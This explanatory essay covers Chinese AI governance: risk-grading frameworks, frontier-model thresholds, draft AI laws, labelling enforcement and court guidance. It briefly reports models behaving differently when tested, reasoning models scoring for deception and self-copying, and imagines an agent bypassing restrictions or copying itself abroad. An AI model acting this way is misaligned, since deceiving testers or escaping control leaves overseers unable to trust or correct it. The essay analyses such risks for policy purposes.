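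The draft also sets an application's overall grade to the strictest one that applies. An application that poses a low risk to information and a major risk to the physical world is therefore graded as major-risk. The numerical content test instead averages good and bad answers. The draft's rule is better for rare and severe dangers, because an average would hide them.

The frameworks define risk grades more precisely than they define what each grade requires. TC260 says measures should match the level of risk. Wen describes a "dynamic balance" in which a project's requirements tighten as its risk rises and loosen as it falls. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies lists three kinds of check that build on each other: the company assesses itself, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators review cases and carry out spot checks.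 Testers are also supposed to change their tests as the technology changes.

Version 3.0 adds a minimum that does not depend on fine distinctions between risk levels. TC260 calls for "timely" measures where AI endangers the public's rights, national security or human survival. For less dangerous innovations, it recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies may make mistakes and correct them. Neither gives officials the power to stop a launch, and "timely" could mean before or after release.

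### Grading a shop's chatbot and a power-grid agent

Suppose a shoe shop in Chengdu puts a chatbot on its website, while a power company is ready to deploy an AI agent in a city of two million people.

| | Shop's chatbot | Power-grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use scenario | Retail: a wrong answer costs a sale or a refund | Electricity supply: a wrong command can cut off homes and hospitals |
| Level of intelligence | Answers questions from a catalogue | Plans several steps and sends commands to equipment |
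| Scale of use | A few hundred customers a day | Two million residents |
| Probable grade | Low | Major or extremely serious |

Anyone can tell that the second system is more dangerous without consulting a three-page appendix. A grading scheme is more useful in closer cases, and small changes to the chatbot can produce them. The shop might let it issue refunds, which would make it more independent. A national shopping platform might then buy the chatbot and offer it to 300 million customers. The setting would still be retail and the model would be the same, but a fault could now expose the personal data of a large part of the population. One assessor might raise the grade by one level and another by three, and both could defend the choice.

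For the grid agent, the likelihood of a failure is harder to estimate than its severity. Engineers can estimate severity fairly well because they know which lines supply which hospitals and how long the backup generators last. They also have decades of records on how often transformers break down, but no such record exists for a new AI model.

Testing can supply only part of the answer. Suppose the power company simulates 1,000 days of operation and the agent never issues a dangerous command. An agent with a 0.3 percent chance of issuing one on any given day would still pass this test about 5 percent of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The test is therefore just long enough to rule out a daily risk of 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not a slightly lower risk, which would still mean about one dangerous command a year. To rule out a rate of one per century with the same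 confidence, the company would need to simulate about 110,000 days without a dangerous command.

The calculation assumes that the simulated days resemble real ones and that the agent does not notice the difference. TC260 itself reports that some models behave differently when tested, which casts doubt on the second assumption.

Assessors have to judge how likely a disaster is without being able to measure it. A cautious assessor could grade by severity alone and put every AI system that controls critical infrastructure in the top two levels. But the State Council wants agents and smart devices in use across most of the economy by 2027, and grading this way would slow down the industries it hopes to modernise. Assessors will therefore be under pressure to call the likelihood small, which the scheme allows as long as they can give reasons.

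In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the existing schemes for grading language-model risks fragmented and propose a three-level scheme of their own. AI and human experts together describe real incidents on standard "risk label cards". The risks are then scored with a modified version of DREAD, a software-security method that rates a threat by factors such as the damage it could do and the number of users it would affect. This should make assessments easier to compare, and readers can see which score produced the grade, although the scores still depend on judgement.

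A more basic problem with using the grades to control releases is that they apply to uses of AI, not to models. If the shop and the power company had built their systems on the same model, that model would be low-risk in Chengdu and possibly extremely serious in the other city. A laboratory about to publish a frontier model's weights can assess only one of the three dimensions, the model's level of intelligence, because a model has no scenario or scale until someone uses it.

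### Open-source models

Version 2.0 paid much more attention to open-source models than its predecessor because Chinese developers were now releasing so many of them. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment note that the government had generally supported such models until then. The framework did not reverse that support, but it treated open release as a source of risk as well as an achievement.

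In version 3.0, TC260 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove or weaken its safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy when somebody finds a flaw. The company keeps control of a closed model, but outsiders find it hard to inspect the rules the company applies, and users cannot adjust them. The comparison is fair, but the weaknesses of open models are more serious for security because a government can order a company to explain its rules but cannot get published weights back.

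TC260 has also set out prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models. The presenter of the state television programme on which Wen appeared called them "red lines", in the version of the interview published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). By this description, the prohibitions restrict how people use a model after its release and do not stop a laboratory from releasing it.

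This fits Beijing's general support for open models, because developers can keep releasing them and the burden falls on those who misuse them. It could work reasonably well when a Chinese company seeks a filing for a service built on downloaded weights, since officials can ask how the company obtained and altered the model. It will do little about a criminal group abroad. The framework also has no legal force, so its prohibitions amount to strong advice unless the act also breaks a law.

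When the presenter asked whether such limits would hold back innovation, Wen replied that insecure innovation can destroy more than it creates, and so may not count as real progress. This is a good argument for careful design, but it depends on recognising insecure innovations in advance. For open weights, that means testing what a model can do before release.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for developers of highly capable general-purpose models. The framework starts from the model's abilities. It covers misuse for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and large-scale manipulation, as well as accidents, harm to society as a whole, and loss of control.

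The framework has two kinds of threshold. A *yellow line* is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level. A *red line* marks a risk that the developer should not accept. The lines divide models into three zones, and each zone has a response:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model in the normal way and continue to monitor it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment.
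- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

Assessors grade a model's risk by considering three things together: what the model can do (its *enabling capability*), who or what might turn that ability to harm (the *threat source*), and where the model would operate and with what access (the *deployment environment*). The threat source can be a criminal, a terrorist, or the model's own tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive its developers.

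For the power-grid agent, the capability might be skill at finding flaws in industrial control software. The threat might be a hacker who takes over the agent, or the agent's own tendency to bypass restrictions. The environment is a live connection to the grid. Together, these create a plausible path to a blackout. If the power company cuts the connection and uses the agent only to advise human operators, a blackout becomes much harder to cause, even though the model is as skilled as before. A developer can reduce the risk by changing any of the three.

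A developer that releases open weights loses two of these options. It cannot choose who downloads the model or what they connect it to, so it has to assume that some users will be malicious and some settings badly protected. It can control only the model's capability. The same model could therefore be acceptable behind a company's own interface but unacceptable as a public download. TC260's scheme cannot easily express this difference because it assigns a grade only once the use is known.

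| | TC260's grading scheme | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | An application of AI | A frontier model |
| What assessors examine | Use scenario, level of intelligence, scale of use | Capability, threat source, deployment environment |
| Result | Five levels, in version 2.0 and the draft standard | Green, yellow or red zone |
| Strongest response | Stricter measures to match the grade | Suspension of development, deployment or both |
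| Legal force | None of its own | None of its own |

In a technical report published the same month, the laboratory applied the method to a group of leading models. None crossed a red line, and all stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most entered the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models entered it for deception and the ability to copy themselves. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

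These results are now more than a year old, and the verdict on cyberattack is the most outdated. Within nine months, Anthropic was restricting a model because of its hacking ability. The "could not rule out" result for biology shows that this framework also relies on judgement. Tests can show that a model answers difficult laboratory questions, but judging whether it could help someone build a real weapon requires assumptions about who is using it and what other resources they have. The framework's advantage over TC260's scheme is that assessors have to state those assumptions and developers know beforehand what a red result is supposed to mean.

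### Guidance that regulators can measure against

None of these texts by itself requires anyone to halt a release. DataGuidance's *China*, a summary for lawyers, describes version 1.0 as guidance, not a law or a national standard, and the same is true of the two later versions. The grading standard is still a draft, and national standards of this type are normally recommended, not mandatory. The Shanghai framework applies only to developers that choose to adopt it. A laboratory whose own experts placed a model in the red zone could publish the weights immediately without breaking a duty under any of these documents.

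Wen does not dispute this but thinks companies should take the framework seriously anyway. Even though it isn't mandatory, Wen argues, regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise a company. Chinese statutes often tell companies to manage risks without saying how much is enough. An official judging whether a power company took proper care with its agent will want a published list to check against, and TC260's is the obvious choice. Wen adds that a company that follows the guidance will also earn more trust from its customers.

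China Briefing makes a similar case about the draft standard. Regulators often use recommended standards as benchmarks when they judge compliance with binding laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. State-owned companies may ask for conformity in their tenders before any law requires it. The publication also says the government could later attach tougher filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher grades. China Briefing belongs to a firm that sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in encouraging early preparation, but none of these steps would be unusual in China.

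The content tests are the best precedent for how the framework could influence companies without being law. TC260's 2024 document had no legal force of its own either, but companies follow it because the CAC uses it to decide on filings. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading scheme in version 2.0 as a rubric that industry regulators can apply. This is already happening to some extent. In July 2026, TC260 invited organisations to help draft AI security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, according to China Briefing.

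One weakness of this precedent is that companies pass the content test because they need a filing number to launch a public chatbot, and nobody issues a number for a risk grade. The grid agent may never come before the CAC because it does not serve the public in the sense of the Interim Measures, and a laboratory that only publishes weights probably will not either. In these cases, a regulator would most likely use the framework after an accident, to decide who was careless. That may still make companies more careful, but it is not the same as review before release.

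Officials who examine a system in advance would still need better tests to grade its risks. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told state television in an interview republished by 央广网 that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's safety barriers.

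## 2023–2026: Proposals for a licence and a general AI law

The CAC can withhold a filing number from a public chatbot, but it has no clear power over a laboratory that trains a model and only publishes the weights. A statute could give a regulator the power to refuse such a model if it found the model too dangerous. Chinese scholars have written several complete drafts of an AI law since 2023. The government has promised such a law, dropped it from its plans and promised it again, but has not published a draft of its own.

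### A permit before training

In August 2023, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, published version 1.0 of a Model AI Law, which is available in English from DigiChina. The group proposed a National AI Office that would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services. Those on the list would need a permit, while all others would need only a filing.

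Article 24 would require a company to get the permit before it researched, developed or provided a listed product. The definition of development includes designing algorithms, labelling data and training models, so the state could refuse a permit before a model was built.

The scholars left the list itself to the National AI Office, which would choose the entries according to AI's economic and social importance and the harm that could follow if somebody attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained a system. These criteria closely follow the Data Security Law's test for classifying data. They suit a stolen database better than a model that deceives its testers, because such a model could do harm without any outside attack.

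If the office put frontier models on the list, a laboratory that wanted to train one would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would need specialists in safety and human supervision, an ethics review system, emergency plans, and enough money and equipment. It would also have to submit a security assessment report. Because the model would not yet have been trained, officials would have to rely on the laboratory's plans and on what similar models had done.

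The office would have ten working days to check the papers and 45 days to decide, which it could extend by ten days. A complete application would therefore take about ten weeks at most, not much longer than the two months Beijing reports for an average chatbot filing. The office would have to give written reasons for a refusal, which the CAC does not have to do when a model keeps failing its tests.

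A permit to develop the model would not automatically allow its release. Each permit would have a fixed scope and duration, and the laboratory would have to apply again if it went beyond them or if technical improvements changed the risks. The office could therefore reconsider a finished model that proved unexpectedly good at hacking before the public got access. The same rule would probably cover publishing the model's weights, because the scope of the laboratory's development permit could exclude publication.

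A company that worked without a permit would face an order to stop and a fine of up to 4 percent of its previous year's revenue. The office could also suspend a permit if a company broke the law and a major security incident occurred, and revoke it if the company failed to correct the problem.

For products outside the list, the scholars proposed rules looser than current practice. A company could launch first and file within ten working days, and officials would have to accept complete filings within 30 working days. Companies might no longer have to wait for a filing number before launching an ordinary chatbot, although the draft keeps security assessments that other national rules require.

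In DigiChina's forum on the draft, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, called the draft flexible and pragmatic. Zhou also said it had provisions to address the risks of increasingly advanced models, but stressed that it was non-governmental and an early step in a long process.

The group revised its text within weeks, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The negative list remained in version 2.0 and also appears in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*.

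The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* describes version 2.0 of the draft as part of a government-funded project and notes that legislators have relied on such expert drafts to varying degrees. The funding shows official interest in the subject, but it does not make the licence a government proposal.

### Special duties for "critical AI"

A second group of scholars wanted to supervise powerful models without a general licence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which became known as the Scholars' Draft, on 16 March 2024. Most of them were law professors, but one was an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry.

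Article 49 of their draft requires a licence only where another law or a State Council regulation already demands one. Instead of a negative list, the scholars created a category of "critical AI", which would cover:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power networks;
- AI with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, above "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
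- other cases that laws or State Council regulations specify.

The scholars left the numerical thresholds for foundation models to later standards. If a model had to meet all three thresholds, an unreleased model could not qualify, because it would have no users yet. Officials could avoid this problem by treating either computing power or the number of parameters as sufficient.

Under this draft, the Hangzhou laboratory could train its model without approval. Before offering it, the laboratory would have to assess the risks itself or hire someone to do so, and keep the report for at least three years. If officials then classified the model as critical, the laboratory would have to register it within seven working days of being notified. It would also need a security department, a named person in charge and an emergency plan, and would have to assess the model at least once a year and report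 to the authorities. Officials could also carry out random inspections and tests.

These duties would give the state much more information about frontier models than it gets now. But if the laboratory had published the weights before it received the notice, registration would come too late to stop their spread.

| | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under special control | Products and services on a negative list | Critical AI, including large foundation models |
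| Who decides | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, under a coordinating body |
| Before training | Permit for anything on the list | No new permit |
| Before release | Permit for anything on the list | Developer's own risk assessment |
| Other systems | Filing within ten working days of launch | Developer's own risk assessment |
| New power to refuse a model | Yes, with written reasons | No |

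Both groups wanted to encourage the industry as well as control it. Zhang Linghan, who led work on the Scholars' Draft, told Global Times that it could prevent security risks while guiding the healthy development of Chinese AI. The Model Law would make the National AI Office responsible for developing and managing AI. An office with both jobs might hesitate to refuse a licence for a model that could put China ahead of the United States.

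### The bill leaves the plan and returns

A government bill normally starts as an entry in the yearly work plans of the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws between the congress's annual sessions. In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI Law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the committee. It listed the bill again in 2024, and Akin Gump expected the committee to receive it that year (*China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, 2024).

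No draft appeared. In 2025 the State Council stopped listing an AI Law by name and referred more loosely to legislation for AI's "healthy development". Some members of the legislature kept asking for a full law. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) describes proposals by Quan Heng and several other deputies. *Legal Daily*, an official newspaper, reported the proposals on its front page that June. The legislature's website republished the article the same day, so the idea was evidently still acceptable.

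Meanwhile, the state added narrower measures, including labels for AI-generated content and an AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law. The rules on ethics review come closest to the Model Law's permit because they apply to research and require outside experts to review high-risk work, but they do not have a state office decide whether a laboratory may train a model. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, high-risk work includes the deep integration of humans and machines and AI that can mobilise public opinion.

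The general law returned to the agenda in 2026, at first only as a subject for research. In March the legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more study of AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reports that the justice minister, He Rong, made a similar promise three days later.

On 11 May the State Council went further, promising in its legislative work plan to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) places the promise in the plan's preface. The State Council also wanted faster work on narrower subjects, such as data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

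The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. As quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), it called for the responsible bodies to speed up research and drafting, with review to be arranged "as circumstances allow" (视情). A firm place on the schedule is a much stronger sign that a bill will move forward. Of the 16 bills the committee had scheduled for submission in 2025, only four were still pending when ADVANT Nctm (2026) reviewed its progress.

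On 31 July Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, mentioned the "AI Law" by name and promised to speed up its legislative process. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that Jiang praised the trillion-parameter open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot before comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

### Whether to wait

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, the academy behind the Model Law, has given the best public explanation for the delay. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi defended China's practice of making narrow rules first and a unified law later. Zhi argued that the uses of AI differ so much between industries that separate rules can be more precise, while a law covering everything might end up as a set of empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would also give national legislators examples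 to learn from.

Zhi would have lawmakers wait to legislate until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the present rules work. This makes sense for a law on copyright or liability, where mistakes can usually be fixed. It is less convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because lawmakers would be waiting for experience they should be trying to avoid. AI also changes so quickly that they may never understand it well enough.

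*AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the official news magazine Liaowang, similarly describes local AI legislation as a trial for national security rules. A city can usefully test rules on robots or data this way, but it is badly placed to decide whether a laboratory may publish a frontier model, because the weights would immediately be available across China and abroad.

Zhi does see a need for stronger legal authority, and wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law over the next three to five years. This would give the CAC's review a stronger legal basis, and a statute could also set a deadline for the review and give companies a right to reasons. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told the same newspaper that a general law should mainly settle which bodies decide which questions and by what procedure. That would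 be useful in itself because authority over AI is split among so many agencies.

The objection that licensing burdens industry is stronger against a broad licence than a narrow one. Version 2.0 of the Model Law separated licensing from registration to spare most companies excessive compliance costs, according to Akin Gump. If the negative list contained only a few frontier models, the licence would hardly affect a shop with a chatbot. But the office could lengthen the list at any time, and a start-up might struggle to raise money for research that officials could forbid the following year.

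The State Council could require a licence to train or release frontier models without waiting for the legislature, so the objections to a sprawling general law do not fully explain why China has no such licence. The leadership has not used this route, which suggests it does not want a licence yet, perhaps because it fears slowing down Chinese laboratories.

### The announcement of 3 November 2026

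Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the most detailed recent statement at a press conference in Beijing on 3 November. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation to build the main framework of an AI legal system. Separate laws would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the entire life cycle of AI.

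The only timetable was the 15th Five-Year Plan period, 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *国家发展改革委新闻发布会聚焦培育壮大新动能* (2026). Wang gave no date for a draft. In a December blog post, the translator David Cowhig expects the legislature to discuss a draft in 2027 and pass it that year or in 2028, but he cites no official schedule.

None of the Chinese reports of the briefing mentions approval before training or release. "Life cycle" means the standards would apply from development to deployment, and a developer could meet a standard during training without asking permission to begin. Two of Wang's other proposals would make regulation lighter. One was for regulatory sandboxes, and the other was for agencies to accept one another's findings so that companies would not have to repeat the same review.

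The standards could still block a release if the government made them mandatory, but Wang did not say whether it would. Whether they become mandatory may matter more to a developer of frontier models than the title of the eventual law.

Some foreign coverage made the plan sound more dramatic. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest, relayed a description of it as one of the most comprehensive efforts to keep AI from escaping human control. 央广网, the state radio's website, reported more familiar dangers from the briefing: job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on machines. According to 东方财富网's *国家发改委* (2026), Wang mentioned AI security incidents around the world that year, but used them to argue for international cooperation and shared standards.

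Standards officials have also focused on current problems. On 24 November the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China and several other countries had jointly developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) lists two examples of these risks, deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model, typically through its training data.

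Scholars, meanwhile, have moved on to AI agents. Four days after Wang spoke, Zhejiang University released version 2.0 of its own proposed AI law. According to the news report that Cowhig translated, the new provisions cover what an agent may do on a user's behalf and who is liable when it goes wrong. For instance, asking an agent to compare prices at two restaurants would not authorize it to order or pay for a meal.

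## 2025–2026: What the state can do after release

China has not yet passed its promised general AI law, so regulators draw their powers over released AI from several narrower rules. Nearly all of these apply to services, which gives officials power over companies that run models for other people. Officials usually begin by summoning a company's managers, and they can close the service if the problem continues.

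| Power | Main legal basis | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | Cybersecurity Law; human-like AI rules, Article 29 | Operators of three ByteDance products, April 2026 |
| Warning and order to correct | Interim Measures, Article 21; human-like AI rules, Article 30 | The same three products |
| Suspension of a service | Interim Measures, Article 21; human-like AI rules, Article 30 | Chongqing officials' order to a small business to stop offering ChatGPT, 2024 |
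| Removal from app stores | Deep synthesis rules, Article 13; human-like AI rules, Article 25 | A leading store's removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps, July 2023 |
| Fine | Human-like AI rules, Article 30; higher-ranking statutes | No amount announced in the ByteDance case |

A summons (*yuetan*, 约谈) is a formal meeting at which officials tell a company's legal representative or chief manager what has to change. Under the 2026 rules on human-like AI, officials can call one when they find a fairly large security risk or after an incident. They can do this quickly because they don't have to prove a violation first. The company must then remove the danger.

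### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling AI-generated content is the duty that regulators have enforced most visibly. On 14 March 2025 the CAC released labelling measures and a mandatory national standard, and both took effect on 1 September, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports. They specify what the labels already required by earlier rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI must look like.

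Each item of AI-generated content needs two labels. The explicit label must be noticeable to people, such as a line of text, a symbol or a sound. According to the law firm CMS, the implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and records who produced the content and what kind of content it is. The standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), has a chapter on each type of label and an appendix of examples.

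Suppose a user of Lychee, the imaginary Guangzhou chatbot, makes a picture of a flooded street and posts it on a video platform. Lychee's company must put a visible mark on the picture and a record in the file's metadata. The platform must check that record and warn viewers that the picture is AI-generated. It must also warn them about content it only suspects is AI-generated, which matters because a screenshot loses the metadata. In certain cases, the platform adds its own details to the file so that officials can trace how the picture spread.

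The label shows where a picture came from, but not whether the street really flooded. Someone who wants to start a rumour has good reason to crop out the label, so the rule is easiest to enforce against large companies whose products omit it.

The CAC has done that repeatedly in 2026. On 12 February it closed investigations into several platforms that had spread unlabelled AI content and published them as "typical cases", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026). Chinese agencies often publish such cases to show other companies what they will no longer tolerate.

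The best-known case followed on 28 April, when regulators acted against three products of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok: Jianying, a video editor known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang (Catbox), where users create virtual characters and talk to them; and Jimeng (Dreamina), which generates images and video. Inspectors had found that none of the three labelled AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the fault, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible.

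Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of those penalties, and the announcement mentions no suspension or financial penalty. For a company of ByteDance's size, the public reprimand probably did more harm than any penalty the rules allow. It also showed that regulators are willing to criticise a leading developer's products. But an unlabelled video is easy to correct, so the case is weak evidence of how regulators would treat ByteDance if the correction meant withdrawing its best model.

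By July the pressure had shifted to the platforms that show the content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026) records that short-video platforms had acted on missing labels under a May policy.

### Clean-up campaigns

Individual cases are rare compared with the CAC's *Qinglang* (清朗, roughly "clear and bright") campaigns, in which local offices and platforms spend several months looking for the same list of faults.

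A campaign against the misuse of AI dealt with more than 3,500 products between April and June 2025, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The CAC began another campaign in April 2026, covering model developers, generative platforms, deepfake tools and digital humans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration announced investigation into AI application over data security* (2026). The first phase of the 2026 campaign targeted companies that had skipped filing or registration, as well as weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels.

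On 6 July the CAC published the results of that phase, which Merits & Tree summarise:

- more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products dealt with;
- more than 6 million pieces of unlawful information removed;
- more than 26,000 accounts penalised;
- more than 1,300 AI goods taken off sale;
- nine open-source datasets taken down.

The campaign reached 14,000 products, almost nine times the 1,586 services that had ever completed a generative AI filing or an application registration by 30 June. Some of the 14,000 would not have needed to file, and the CAC did not say how many had failed to file when required. Still, a great many small AI products evidently launch in China without permission and stay available until regulators find them in a campaign. The review before launch seems to work well for companies with a reputation to protect, but much less well for others.

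"Dealt with" (处置) is also a loose term that can cover anything from a warning to a permanent shutdown, and the CAC gave no breakdown. The total has risen fourfold since 2025, possibly in part because the 2026 count includes agents and websites as well as apps.

The companies' contributions show what the regulator wanted from them. Huawei's app store added a special check for filings and labels, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and DeepSeek built anomaly detection into its data collection. MiniMax was credited with spotting and blocking attempts to use its models to write viruses and phishing software, a small sign that the campaigns now reach beyond unwelcome speech.

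The second phase shifted from products to what people make with them, including false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms minors. In Shanghai, platforms removed more than 1.74 million posts and penalised over 4,200 accounts within about a month, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). A machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), gives national figures of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps by the start of September.

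### A new assessment when a companion grows

For most chatbots, Chinese rules set no numerical threshold for when user growth requires a new assessment; the 2018 regulations mention only a sharp rise. The rules on human-like interactive AI, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, set specific thresholds.

The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public in China continuing emotional contact, such as care, company or support. They do not cover customer service, question answering, office help, teaching or research tools unless these involve such contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) names AI companions and virtual relationships as the main targets.

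The Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated the final text in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when:

- it launches a human-like service or adds human-like functions;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
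- a security risk could affect national security or the public interest;
- another circumstance arises that the regulators have specified.

Provincial or national officials can also simply order an assessment.

Lychee answers questions, so these rules do not affect it at first. Then its company adds a "friend" that remembers a user's worries and asks about them the next day. The company has to assess this new human-like function. If 100,000 people use the friend in a month that winter, the company needs another assessment, even if the software has not changed. It needs a third if its engineers later give the friend a lifelike voice that transforms the service.

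The assessors examine different things from those in the content test: how the service recognises and handles a user in crisis, how long people use it and how old they are, how it protects children and the elderly, and how it deals with complaints. Article 22 does not require the company to wait for an answer before it opens the service. But app stores must check a companion app's assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules, so a company has to complete both before its app can be listed. Provincial offices review the reports every year. They can order a company to repeat an assessment it did not do properly, and can inspect its premises.

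The daily duties are more concrete than most Chinese AI rules. Lychee's friend must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave when they ask. It may not pose as a minor's relative or romantic partner. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If the company finds a major security risk, it must limit the function or stop the service without waiting for an order.

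The penalties follow the pattern of the Interim Measures, from a warning to an order to stop the service. Officials can also halt new registrations and, in serious cases or after a refusal, add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms somebody's life or health. A company would fear an order to stop the service more than these fines, which are small. For a service just large enough to trigger a new assessment, the highest ordinary fine comes to one yuan per monthly user.

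A threshold based on the number of users makes sense for emotional dependence, which becomes a social problem as more people use the service. It would work poorly for hacking or biological weapons, where one capable user may be enough to cause serious harm.

### When an incident becomes an emergency

A summons is suited to a fault in one product, but if an AI system caused a blackout or a wave of cyberattacks, officials would turn to the country's general emergency response system. The national emergency plan, which the Party and the State Council revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks it covers.

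As with workplace accidents, officials place most emergencies in one of four grades: ordinary, fairly serious, major or extremely serious. In principle, provincial leaders take command of events in the top two grades, city leaders of fairly serious ones and county leaders of ordinary ones. TC260's standard for cybersecurity incidents also has four grades, based on the importance of the system affected, the loss of business and the harm to society.

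If the power company's agent from the earlier example cut power to a city of two million people, the response would be much like the response to a storm. The company would disconnect the agent and report the failure, and the province would probably take charge. Restoring power to hospitals would at first take priority over finding the cause.

The grades are harder to apply to an event whose harm is not yet visible. If a laboratory discovered that its model had copied itself to a server abroad, but no one had been hurt and no business had stopped, an official who counts damage might call this an ordinary incident and leave it to the county. TC260's frameworks grade risk in advance and would rate such a system by what it could do, but that grade does not determine who takes command.

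TC260 is preparing more specific instructions. In July 2026 it sought organisations to draft an emergency-management guide. The weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* reports that the guide will be one of a series of six technical guidance documents on AI security. Each drafting organisation must belong to one of the committee's working groups and assign a technical specialist to the work.

### What the courts added in September 2026

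Regulators can stop a service, but they do not compensate the people it has hurt. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance for judges, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that this policy document creates no new law, but lower courts will give it considerable weight when they apply the Civil Code and other statutes to AI.

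Unless a statute provides otherwise, the injured person has to show that a developer, provider or user was at fault. Suppose Lychee generates a false claim that a real schoolteacher has a criminal conviction. The company is not automatically liable. The teacher has to notify it, with proof of identity and some initial evidence. If the company then fails to take prompt action, such as stopping the false answer, it is liable for the harm. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended this rule in Beijing News, arguing that a provider cannot foresee and check every answer.

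Chinese courts had reached different results before. In the country's first case about an AI "hallucination", or invented fact, the judges cleared the provider, but in another case a provider was held responsible for a made-up criminal charge, according to the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily. The notice rule should make such cases more predictable.

The teacher may not be able to wait for a trial. Under Article 8, anyone with evidence that delay would cause irreparable damage to their reputation or other personal rights can ask the court to order an immediate stop. This lets private individuals act against a running service regardless of the CAC's priorities.

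The court chose a stricter rule for AI products with a physical body, such as self-driving cars. The law professor Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) that these fall under product liability because they can injure people directly. The victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. Judges should consider the product's purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had.

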